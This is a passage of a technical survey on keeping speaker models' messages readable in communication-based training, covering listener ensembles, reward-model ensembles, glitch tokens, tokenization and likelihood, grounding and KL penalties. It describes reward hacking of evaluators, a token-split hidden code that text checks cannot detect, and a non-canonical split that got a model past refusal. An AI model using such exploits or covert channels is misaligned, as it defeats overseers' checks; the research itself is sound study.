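A weakness of the test is that the low-overlap strings are not a random sample of unfamiliar text. They came from a speaker whose training had steered it towards strings that raise a single listener's confidence, so that listener was almost certain to have low entropy on them. The 30 listeners were tested on strings fitted to a different listener. The comparison therefore cannot show how often a single listener is overconfident about an arbitrary string. But the strings that matter for training are the ones a speaker will find, and the single listener failed on those.

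Entropy also differs from calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. When the large-vocabulary speaker plays with its own listener, the listener is confident and right 94% of the time on new games, so its confidence is roughly justified. But this holds only for messages from that speaker. If a person typed "Pagan Mix" without knowing the code, the listener would probably still answer confidently, and it would be right about a third of the time. The diagnosis is better stated as a problem with the basis for the listener's confidence, because no caption gave those tokens a meaning.

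The listener's design helps explain its confidence. Its softmax depends only on the differences between the scores of the three images, so an image that scores 5 points higher than the other two gets a probability of 0.99. Training on captions teaches the listener to push the scores of different images far apart. The training data includes no meaningless text, for which the scores should stay close together. An unfamiliar token's untrained embedding still moves the scores, in a direction that depends on that listener's random starting values.

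### Averaging up to 30 listeners

The remedy follows from the fact that such accidents differ between listeners. Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener in the speaker's loss with the average of n listeners:

L(t|u) = [L₁(t|u) + L₂(t|u) + … + L_n(t|u)] / n

Each listener had its own random starting values and its own training games, and no two shared any part of their networks. If one of 30 listeners gives the target a probability of 0.99 when it reads "floopy globber", and the other 29 give it a third on average, the combined probability is 0.36 and the speaker's loss is 1.04, close to the loss for a useless message. If all 30 give the target 0.98 for "the red circle", the loss is 0.02, so the speaker gains far more from the English phrase.

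Averaging over listeners has the same effect on the gradients. The best of about 51,000 random token scores is, on average, 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging the scores of 30 independent listeners with equal weight divides the standard deviation by √30, or about 5.5, so the best meaningless token is then only about 0.8 of the original standard deviations above the mean. A word that every listener learned from captions keeps its full advantage.

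Averaging over listeners makes unreadable codes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each listener responds to a meaningless string by choosing one of the three images at random, with full confidence. For the average probability of the target to reach 0.9, at least 27 of the 30 listeners must choose it, which has a chance of about one in six billion. A speaker that can send 10^47 different messages would still have about 10^37 that pass in any one game, though it would be very unlikely to find one before it found the word "red".

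The gap between the speaker's own listeners and held-out ones narrowed as the number of listeners rose from 1 to 10, 20 and 30, and the speaker still succeeded on new games. Caption tokens made up 48.4% of the speaker's tokens when it was trained with 30 listeners, compared with 1% with one listener.

Wang and colleagues also tried dropout as a substitute for many listeners that needs less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal values, so running one network 30 times gives 30 slightly different answers to average. With a share of 10%, the average was as confident about low-overlap strings as the single listener was, and the speaker still failed with held-out listeners. Shares of 20% and 30% gave the same result.

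Wang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, but it may be explained by where they applied the dropout, which was inside the image network and between the two recurrent layers that read the message. All 30 runs therefore shared the same trained weights and the same embedding for "Pagan", so whatever accident made that token useful was present in every run. The messages are consistent with this. The speaker trained with dropout sent "suppressed", "Pagan" and "Mix" for the red target, the same odd choices as the speaker trained against one plain listener. The speaker trained with 30 separate listeners sent "rect rect rect rect".

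### What the 30 listeners did not fix

That last message probably repeats the first piece of "rectangle". For the grey target the speaker sent "gray gray gray". A person could act on such messages but wouldn't write them. The loss has no term that discourages repetition, and Wang and colleagues dropped the length penalty that White and colleagues had used.

About half of the speaker's tokens still came from outside the captions, and the figure varied a lot between runs, with an error of 12.3 points. Token overlap can also overstate how good a description is. Wang and colleagues point out that "red green shape" would count as full overlap but could still be a bad description of a red shape.

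They made a second comparison using GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. They measured the distance between the vector for the true caption and the vector for the speaker's message, where a smaller distance means a closer topic. They also measured it using only the first word of each message, because the speakers repeat themselves and this distorts a sum of word vectors.

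| Speaker | Distance, all words added | Distance, first word only |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 9.20 ± 3.74 | 6.43 ± 2.54 |
| 51,000 tokens, 30 listeners | 10.37 ± 2.41 | 8.52 ± 0.50 |
| 51,000 tokens, one listener | 13.03 ± 3.62 | 8.72 ± 0.44 |

Measured by summed word vectors, the speaker trained with 30 listeners is closer to the captions than the speaker trained with one. Measured by first words, the two are almost equally close, and both are much farther from the captions than the speaker with 15 tokens. Repetition can distort the sums but not the first-word figures, so the word vectors add little to the evidence from held-out listeners.

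Neither study used human listeners. The scores show that other neural listeners with the same design, trained on the same kind of captions, could use the messages. That evidence is enough for "gray gray gray", but only human listeners can settle White and colleagues' doubts about their Colors speaker.

### Three changes at once

The step from 15 tokens to 51,000 enlarged the vocabulary, replaced whole words with BPE tokens, and left nearly all of the listener's embeddings untrained. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes. Wang and colleagues did not try a vocabulary of 51,000 whole words, which would have tested size without BPE, or GPT-2's tokens with embeddings copied from GPT-2, which would have tested size without the untrained embeddings.

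BPE itself is the least likely cause. The listener looks up an embedding for each token and has no access to its letters, so it makes no difference whether a token that never occurred in training came from a merge, a dictionary or someone's imagination. Any vocabulary of 51,000 entries should have produced the same result if the captions used only a few dozen of them. BPE matters here because it made vocabularies of this size normal.

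The 2020 Colors data help separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of untrained embeddings. The Colors vocabulary of about 1,400 tokens is almost a hundred times larger than ShapeWorld's, but all of its tokens come from people's descriptions in the game. The speaker had about 14,000 training games, close to the 15,000 in the later study, and reached 94% with a held-out listener. So the method still works with a much larger vocabulary when the listener has learned most of it. The comparison is loose, because the two studies use different data, and White and colleagues stopped training when a validation listener did best, which would have hidden some overfitting.

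If untrained embeddings are the main cause, the effect should disappear with a pretrained listener. Such a listener has trained embeddings for nearly all its tokens, and would have read "Pagan" in many contexts unrelated to red shapes.

### Optimised text for pretrained readers

Prompt optimisation gives an indirect test. It searches for a short text that makes a frozen pretrained model do a task well. The search acts as the speaker and the model as the listener, although the search usually produces one text for a whole task rather than a new message for each game.

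Unreadable prompts can still work better than readable ones. *AutoPrompt*, a method that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens, found the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" for the OPT language model with 1.3 billion parameters. According to *Unnatural language processing* (2023), this string worked better than the wording "belongs to the continent of" at getting the model to name the continent of a given place. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning instead of gradients from the reader. Its speaker was a frozen pretrained language model with one small trainable component, and its reader was a frozen RoBERTa model that received prompts of two or five tokens. The five-token prompts beat hand-written ones on every text classification dataset in the paper's main comparison, though they were often ungrammatical gibberish. Trained embeddings in both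 the speaker and the reader are therefore not enough to keep the text readable.

However, this gibberish is less arbitrary than "Pagan Mix", whose connection to red was an accident. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rarer in the training data. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) sorts the tokens of such prompts into fillers, which unrelated tokens can replace, and keywords with at least a loose connection to the output. Human experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens after the fact, which no expert could have done with "Pagan Mix". Melamed and colleagues also report that a small part of the model's internal activity clearly separates optimised prompts from natural text. A pretrained listener may therefore have the information it needs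 to answer such strings less confidently, even though its output does not use it.

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran what amounts to a held-out listener test on 15 pretrained models, which had to complete facts such as a person's place of birth. They used AutoPrompt with one model to choose five tokens for each of 41 types of fact, then gave the same tokens to other models.

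| Prompts | Accuracy of BERT (base) | Accuracy of T5 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 34.8% | 28.2% |
| Tuned on BERT | 50.1% | 32.3% |
| Tuned on T5 | 20.8% | 42.0% |
| Tuned on both | 41.1% | 44.5% |

Prompts tuned on one model lost much of their advantage on the other. Those tuned on BERT still beat hand-written prompts on T5, but those tuned on T5 did worse than hand-written prompts on BERT. Deng and colleagues found that their gibberish kept much of its effect on other models, but a new listener did no better than chance on Wang and colleagues' codes. Unreadable messages can pass a held-out listener test when the listeners have read similar text, so passing it is weaker evidence of readable English than it was in 2021.

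Tuned prompts contained non-words with BPE and with two other tokenization methods. Of the two models in the table, BERT uses WordPiece and T5 uses Unigram, and both have vocabularies of about 30,000 tokens. Real English words made up 82% of the strings between spaces or punctuation marks in prompts tuned on BERT, 72% in those tuned on T5, and 69% in those tuned on a GPT-2 model, which uses BPE. The figure for hand-written prompts was 99%. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that non-words are one reason prompts transfer poorly between models, because different models may split a non-word such as "slalomgraphers" into different tokens.

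Tuning on BERT and T5 together formed a two-model ensemble, in which one model proposed tokens and the other chose among them. The resulting prompts averaged 29.5% across all 15 models, compared with 26.9% for BERT alone and 18.9% for T5 alone, and 86% of their strings were real words. The choice of models mattered, since combining T5 with a GPT-2 model gave 16.0%, worse than either model alone.

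### Ensembles of pretrained scorers

The same question has come up on a larger scale with reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to score a response by how much people would like it. Developers train language models to raise that score, but the score can rise while the responses get worse, which is called reward hacking. Averaging over several reward models corresponds to Wang and colleagues' use of 30 listeners.

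Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined what makes such an ensemble work. They pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The accuracies of these 25 typically differed by about a percentage point or less on ordinary test data, but the models disagreed when responses differed from the training data. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

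Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then counted how often the chosen summary beat the original model's. It won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average over five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an average over five that were pretrained separately. Combining the scores in other ways, such as taking the median or penalising disagreement, made little difference. Wang and colleagues' listeners resemble the separately pretrained group, since the listeners had only the captions in common.

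Errors that all members shared survived in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was quality, but became shorter and dropped their numbers when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They think dropout has the same limitation.

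That seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose 30 listeners did detect strings far from their training data. The results probably differ because of what the models had learned about those strings. The 2021 listeners had untrained embeddings for most tokens, so their reactions were random and independent, and averaging could cancel them. The untrained embeddings that caused the problem may therefore also have made averaging work so well. Pretrained models have learned something about every common token, much of it from the same kind of text, so their errors can coincide.

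A formula shows how much independence matters. If n listeners have equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent listeners. With ρ = 0, thirty listeners count as thirty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, 30 listeners would count as 2.4, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. The nine judges were reading ordinary sentences, so the correlation could be higher or lower for strings that a speaker has fitted to them.

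Adding listeners cannot reveal an error they all share either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every member of an ensemble gives a message a high score, either the message is good, or it is bad and every member overrates it by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone, including any measure of disagreement, can distinguish them. Low disagreement among 30 listeners therefore does not prove that a message means what they take it to mean. The entropy test in the 2021 study could detect the problem only because the listeners made different errors.

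Afrin and Shihab also tested an ensemble of five reward models and judges on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a small language model wrote 32 answers and the ensemble picked one. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its average member did, and none of the more elaborate ways of weighting the members reliably beat a plain average. The small model got only 3% of its answers right, so this is a narrow test.

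Training against an ensemble tests it more severely than picking among 32 answers does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same kind of mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that a language model, without access to the true answer, would say "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The trained model had started repeating its final answer and writing that this was the only logical conclusion.

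Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators (the model itself and three frozen models from other developers). The reward became smoother, but the model still collapsed into stock phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. When a model exploits a pretrained listener, its text can stay in English while losing value as evidence, so a check for real words would not have caught the problem here.

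Giving the evaluator outside information worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and 1% was enough to prevent most of the damage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) suggests something similar for reward models that developers retrain in several rounds. Ensembles performed about as well as other ways of combining reward models, and they gained the most from larger reward models (160 million parameters instead of 70 million). The most robust approach, however, was to train the reward model on the human preference data from all rounds and restart the language model from its supervised version each round.

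How far to trust a held-out listener also depends on whether it has outside information. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained models with a larger T5 model, trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and with Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 scores revealed more reward hacking. For a speaker with a pretrained listener, a second listener fine-tuned from the same base model would be a poor test, and one with different pretraining would be better. The equivalent of Rentschler and Roberts's 1% would be to have people play as listeners in a small share of the games and to train the listener on their choices.

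## Rare tokens, duplicate tokens and multiple ways to split a string

The listeners in Wang and colleagues' study had untrained embeddings for about 99.9% of their vocabulary. A pretrained listener has far fewer, but still some, because developers usually build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. BPE also gives one word several token numbers and allows many token sequences to spell the same string, and a speaker can exploit both.

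### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Land and Bartolo call a token under-trained if it is nearly or entirely absent from the model's training text. They look for such tokens in the model's weights. If a model has separate input and output tables, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters towards zero at every step, keeps shrinking the embedding, so it ends up close to zero if the token never appears. If a model uses one table for both, they compare the directions of its rows instead. Training lowers the scores of all tokens that did not come next, which pushes the rows of never-seen tokens in the same direction. A row that points in nearly the same direction as those of deliberately unused tokens therefore suggests an under-trained token.

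Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that should make a model repeat a given token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. As a check, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. They found 191 under-trained tokens, including 175 that the 2% search had already identified.

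| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed under-trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX probably has so few under-trained tokens because its tokenizer and model learned from the same text. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but learned from different text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. BPE adds to the problem by leaving intermediate units in the vocabulary. GPT-2, for example, has the token " TheNitrome", a step towards the username " TheNitromeFan". A single document can be enough to create a token. In StarCoder2, one file of answers to a word game produced several tokens for Swiss German dialects.

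Newer models inherit such tokens. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examines more than 1,600 long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Many come from spam, and GPT-4o cannot explain some of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, its open-weight models extend the same vocabulary to 201,088 tokens. The LessWrong post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the size of each token's embedding in those models to infer which tokens appeared in their training data, although one commenter objected that other factors also affect an embedding's size.

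Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, report much higher shares for ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in its vocabulary, and called a token a glitch token if the model failed at least one task. Glitch tokens made up 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. The models failed the repetition task alone on 7% to 10% of tokens, which is still many times Land and Bartolo's share.

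The two counts measure different things because Land and Bartolo tested only suspicious tokens and required the model to fail on every prompt, while Tang and colleagues required an exact answer to one prompt per task. The results of Tang and colleagues' test also depend on the model's skill. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters have the same vocabulary, but the smaller model failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger on 15,878. Not all such tokens are rare. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that tokens that fail a repetition test made up over 2% of more than 700 million tokens of real text.

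The main risk comes from tokens that are well trained in the speaker but under-trained in the listener. A pretrained speaker seldom sends its own under-trained tokens, because training has pushed their scores far down. But GPT-2 and GPT-J share a vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J. A GPT-2 speaker could send that token to a GPT-J listener even though no training text had shaped the listener's response to it. In Tang and colleagues' example of such a response, a model asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, described a game about building forts. Asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons.

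If a listener's odd reaction to a token happens to favour the target, the reward will reinforce the speaker's use of that token, as with "Pagan" for red. Even 0.1% of a 200,000-token vocabulary is 200 tokens, and a code for three images needs only three. Weight decay offers some protection under Gumbel-Softmax, because a token whose embedding is close to zero has a predicted benefit close to zero. Tokens that appeared a few times in the listener's training data keep larger embeddings and remain a risk. A developer with the listener's weights can run Land and Bartolo's search on them and mask the confirmed tokens in the speaker, which would have almost no effect on ordinary English.

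### One word under several numbers

In GPT-4's vocabulary, "to" and " to" are separate tokens with separate embeddings, and the phrase "to be or not to be" contains both. A word can have up to six forms, because it can appear with or without a leading space and in lower case, with an initial capital or in all capitals. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) found that this vocabulary stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in 4.2 forms on average, including 771 in all six. In ordinary tokenizers that they trained for six languages, duplicates that differ only by a space took up 18% to 39% of the vocabulary.

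A word's forms with and without a leading space may share no tokens. " together" is one token, but "together" without the space is split into "to" and "gether". Land and Meister count 5,178 words that are a single token in only one of the two forms. To measure the effect, they replaced attached spaces with a marker at the edges of each word, so that a whole word has the same form wherever it appears. Language models trained this way needed about 1% fewer bits per byte in English and Russian, but no fewer in Korean.

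Duplicates also distort any score that counts shared tokens, such as Wang and colleagues' share of caption tokens. If every caption starts with a colour, as in "gray shape", and a caption tokenizer splits "rectangle" into "rect" and "angle", the caption tokens include "gray" and the fragment "rect", but not " gray".

| Message | Tokens | Share of caption tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gray shape | gray / ␣shape | 100% |
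| Gray shape | Gray / ␣shape | 50% |
| a gray shape | a / ␣gray / ␣shape | 33% |
| gray gray gray | gray / ␣gray / ␣gray | 33% |
| rectrectrect | rect / rect / rect | 100% |

The most natural phrase, "a gray shape", scores no better than "gray gray gray", and the least readable message gets a perfect score. The score can therefore be too high or too low, and Wang and colleagues' figures are at best a rough guide to readability. Still, a speaker that scored 1% was clearly not writing captions.

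Duplicate tokens can make search less accurate. In *SPARSEUP*, Formal, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a model that represents each document and query by weights on vocabulary tokens and matches them token by token. A query containing " paris" does not match a document containing "Paris" unless the model spreads weight over both. Merging all such variants in the model's output cut the number of entries from about 50,000 to about 34,000 and raised the average ranking score by about 1.5 points out of 100. Merging does not help when a word is split into pieces. In one such word, the piece "cle" activated unrelated entries such as "Cole" and "cane". A readability score should therefore decode the message to text and compare whole words in lower case.

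Capital letters can also carry a code that a reader would overlook. "Red circle", "red circle" and "RED circle" mean the same thing to a person, but a listener that trains with the speaker could learn that they refer to the first, second and third image. All three are readable English, and a score that ignores capitals would treat them as identical. A held-out listener would expose the code, because it could not tell from the capitals which image was the target.

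### Many token sequences for one string

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses " cat" as an example of a string that a model can write in several ways. The string has four characters, including the space, so there are three places to cut it. If the vocabulary contains every possible piece, there are 2³ = 8 token sequences.

| Tokens | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | ␣cat |
| 2 | ␣ / cat, ␣c / at, ␣ca / t |
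| 3 | ␣ / c / at, ␣ / ca / t, ␣c / a / t |
| 4 | ␣ / c / a / t |

A string of n characters can be split into tokens in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. The string " cat" has four characters, counting the space, and can be split in eight ways. The BPE encoder returns only the single token " cat", but a speaker can produce any of the eight sequences.

If the speaker passes its token numbers straight to the listener, the two can use the choice of split as a code. Choosing among the eight splits of " cat" can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits, more than enough to pick one of three images, while anyone reading the decoded text sees " cat" every time. Unlike "floopy globber", this code can't be detected by any check on the text. Even when the speaker isn't using a code, a frozen listener may misread " c" followed by "at", because the encoder never gave it that pair for " cat" during training.

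The simple safeguard is to decode each message to text and encode it again with the listener's own tokenizer. All eight splits then reach the listener as " cat", and the speaker and listener can have different vocabularies. Re-encoding takes little compute, but it blocks the gradient. Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax needs the listener's gradient at the exact tokens the speaker chose. If the listener receives " cat" instead of " c" and "at", there is no gradient for either of the speaker's tokens. Training would then have to rely on the reward alone, which worked far worse for White and colleagues.

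One compromise is to keep the gradient and discard every message whose tokens change when a program re-encodes it. With a pretrained speaker, this should discard few messages. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings and re-encoded them. The tokens changed in 4.1% to 5.2% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers to school mathematics problems, and in at most 0.39% of answers in every other case. The affected tokens never exceeded 0.08% of those sampled. But none of these models had a listener that could reward unusual splits, and an untrained speaker would produce such splits constantly.

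### Mismatch in the speaker's own update

Communication-based training should keep two versions of each message, the sampled tokens for the speaker's update and the re-encoded text for the listener. If the speaker sampled " c" and "at" but the program saved only the text, re-encoding returns " cat", and REINFORCE adjusts the probability of a token that the speaker never sampled. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem for agents, which often call a model through an interface that used to return only text. vLLM, a program for running language models, now returns the token numbers as well. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule that a program should never re-encode tokens it has decoded.

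Dong and Qin measured how much a training update changes when only the split into tokens changes. They computed one update from a batch of answers and another from the same answers with some tokens cut in two, keeping the text and rewards identical. They then compared the distance between these updates with the distance to an update from a different batch. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. The shifts that splitting caused in different batches pointed partly in the same direction, so they may add up over training.

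Weighting the update differently cannot in general correct the mismatch. Dong and Qin prove this for a simple model that stores probabilities in tables. Suppose the possible strings are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and the speaker draws "ab". One tokenizer has a token for each string, and the other has a token for each letter. With whole-string tokens, an update of size λ lowers the score of every other string in proportion to its probability. If "ba" has probability 0.3 and "bb" 0.1, the logarithm of their ratio changes by λ(0.1 − 0.3), so with λ = 1 the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.5. With single-letter tokens, the ratio depends only on the probabilities that follow a first "b". The speaker never drew a first "b", so the ratio stays at 3 whatever the weighting. The two tokenizers give the same result only if the update is zero or "ba" and "bb" are equally likely.

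The effect on training results is less certain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of answers, one model on the sampled tokens and the other with a tenth of them split. The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead over all 18 pairs was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The share of tokens split was also over a hundred times the share that re-encoding changed in their audit.

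He and Xie report a more severe failure in a mathematics agent built on Qwen3-8B with a Python tool, which collapsed before step 50 when the program did not keep the sampled tokens. Different splits are probably only part of the explanation, since programs for agents can also change the text itself. LMSYS (2026) describes how software that reassembles a conversation before each step can trim spaces, reformat a tool call or remove the model's earlier reasoning. Dong and Qin rebuilt nine tool calls this way, and none matched the original text.

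### How well models read unusual splits

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models understand text that is split into tokens in an unusual way. They gave 20 benchmarks to three instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained on examples of requests and answers. The text of each question was split randomly into smaller tokens or into single characters. The table shows how much of their original performance the models kept on average.

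| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The stronger models lost less performance when text was split into non-canonical tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes this tolerance as emerging in large models, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that it varies by language.

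Models that have only been pretrained cope much worse. Given a question split into single characters, they wrote replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model understand unusual splits but perceive them as misspellings, so a pretrained model continues in the same style while an instruction-tuned model answers in ordinary spelling. An instruction-tuned listener will probably understand most oddly split messages, but it may still behave abnormally. Dong and Qin cite work by Geh and colleagues (2025) in which an unusual split of an unsafe request got the model to answer when it would otherwise have refused.

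Some unusual splits improve a model's results. Llama-3.1-8B solved 70.2% of additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, compared with 36.5% under its own tokenizer, which groups them from the left. Tang and colleagues searched for the best alternative split of each glitch token and substituted it before the model read the text, which fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average without changing the model. Deleting the merges that create glitch tokens worked less well. In Qwen3.8 it fixed 41% of them but caused failures on 6.5% of the normal tokens, because some normal tokens are built from glitch tokens, as "Infrastructure" is from "rastructure". The substitution could also replace masking when a speaker needs a word that its listener's tokenizer encodes as a glitch token.

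Re-encoding does not remove the splits that BPE itself makes in less common words. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested whether these splits lower accuracy, using four models on seven tasks. For example, Phi-3.5-mini wrongly answered that ostriches putting their heads into the sand does not imply that they "bury" them there. It answered correctly when "bury", which is two tokens, was replaced with "hide", which is one token. In 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the questions a model got wrong contained significantly more split words than those it got right. The difference was significant in 17 combinations for a penalty that also used the model's probabilities for the pieces. That penalty partly measures how surprising the words are, and rare words may make a question harder however the tokenizer splits them. Pawar and colleagues claim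 only a correlation and call splitting a weak cause of errors, since the models also failed on questions with no split words.

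## Methods that hold a pretrained speaker close to natural language

A pretrained speaker starts with readable English, but rewarding it for the listener's success does not keep it readable. Averaging the reward over many listeners, as Wang and colleagues did, makes it harder to exploit. Other methods act on the speaker itself by adding a term to its objective, choosing a better starting point for training, or restricting the tokens it can send.

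### The translation game without safeguards

Lee and colleagues could measure drift directly because their French-to-English-to-German translation game has a correct English text for every message. Before the communication reward began, the speaker and the listener both had supervised training on translated TED talks (a warm start). They then played the game on photo captions that exist in French, English and German, and the listener kept learning during the game. The researchers used the English captions only to score the speaker's messages with BLEU.

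All the models shared one BPE vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, so each could read the speaker's tokens directly. The table gives the scores for the English messages and for the listener's German. The last four rows give the scores with the safeguards described below.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener trained, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
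| Both trained, communication reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward + images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward + language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward + language model of captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Reward + language model of captions + images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the communication reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Training only the listener raised the German score by 6 points. Training the speaker as well added about 2 more points and caused the entire drop in English.

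One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The speaker's message left out "man" and ended in "table table table table table table", yet the listener's German translation correctly began by mentioning an older man. Training did not reward the speaker for ending a message, so it kept repeating tokens, and Lee and colleagues had to limit each message to the length of the French sentence. Another speaker used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mention a child. No training text linked the two words, so this shared meaning must have developed between the speaker and listener during the game.

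The warm start did not prevent any of this. It gives the speaker ordinary grammar, meanings and word choice at the beginning, but all three can change once training on the reward begins.

### Rewarding likely text

The simplest addition to the reward is the probability that a separate language model gives the message. If g is the correct German sentence and u is the English message, the speaker's reward becomes

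R(u) = log L(g|u) + β_LM · log p_LM(u)

Here p_LM is a language model trained on ordinary English, and the weight β_LM sets how much its score counts. Lee and colleagues add the score once per message. They found that rewarding each word separately worked worse, perhaps because the speaker learned from the frequent language-model rewards and neglected the rarer reward for communication.

A likelihood reward protects grammar and fluency. It raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63 with a model of Wikipedia text, and to 25.05 with a model of photo captions, which resemble the game's text. It also improved the German, so the reward did not reduce the speaker's success in this game.

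The reward does not constrain what a message means, because the language model receives neither the French sentence nor the photograph. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented message, "democracy is a political system", which the speaker could use to mean two elephants and a lion. Their trained speaker made smaller errors. Its message about the old man was almost grammatical but omitted the colour of his jacket, so the colour was also missing from the listener's German. It also ended messages with quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text but rare in captions.

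### Grounding in images

Grounding ties a message to something outside the text. Lee and colleagues took a model that matches images with captions, trained it on photographs with human captions, and added its score to the reward:

R(u) = log L(g|u) + β_G · log p_G(v|u)

where p_G(v|u) is the probability that the model gives to the correct photograph v after reading the message. This model is in effect a second listener. Unlike the German listener, it does not learn during the game, so it cannot adapt to "punk" as a word for a child.

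Grounding protects meaning but hardly constrains grammar. On its own, it raised the English score by less than 2 points. The matching model had learned only to tell photographs apart, and a badly ordered list of the right words may be enough for that. The model is also a neural network with gaps in its training, so a speaker could in principle exploit it as Wang and colleagues' speakers exploited theirs.

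The division of labour shows in the kinds of words the speaker still produces. On a test set of TED talks, Lee and colleagues counted how often the speaker produced a word of a given kind when the human translation contained it.

| Kind of word | Reward only | + language model | + language model and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners ("a", "the") | 57% | 72% | 74% |
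| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language model restored the small grammatical words, hardly affected nouns and verbs, and made adjectives rarer. Adding images brought the adjectives back and improved the nouns and verbs.

The evidence is weaker for grounding than for the likelihood reward. When a language model was already in use, adding images raised the English score by 1.1 to 2 points. Lee and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one typical run with images and one without. Scores from repeated runs had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.9 points, about as large as the gain. Grounding also requires something to ground the text in, which many tasks lack.

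### The KL penalty

A KL penalty compares the speaker with a fixed reference model S₀, often a copy of the speaker from before the reward training. The objective is

average reward − β · KL(S‖S₀)

where KL(S‖S₀) is the sum, over all utterances u, of S(u) · log [S(u) / S₀(u)]. The divergence is zero when the speaker matches the reference. It grows when the speaker often sends text that the reference would rarely produce.

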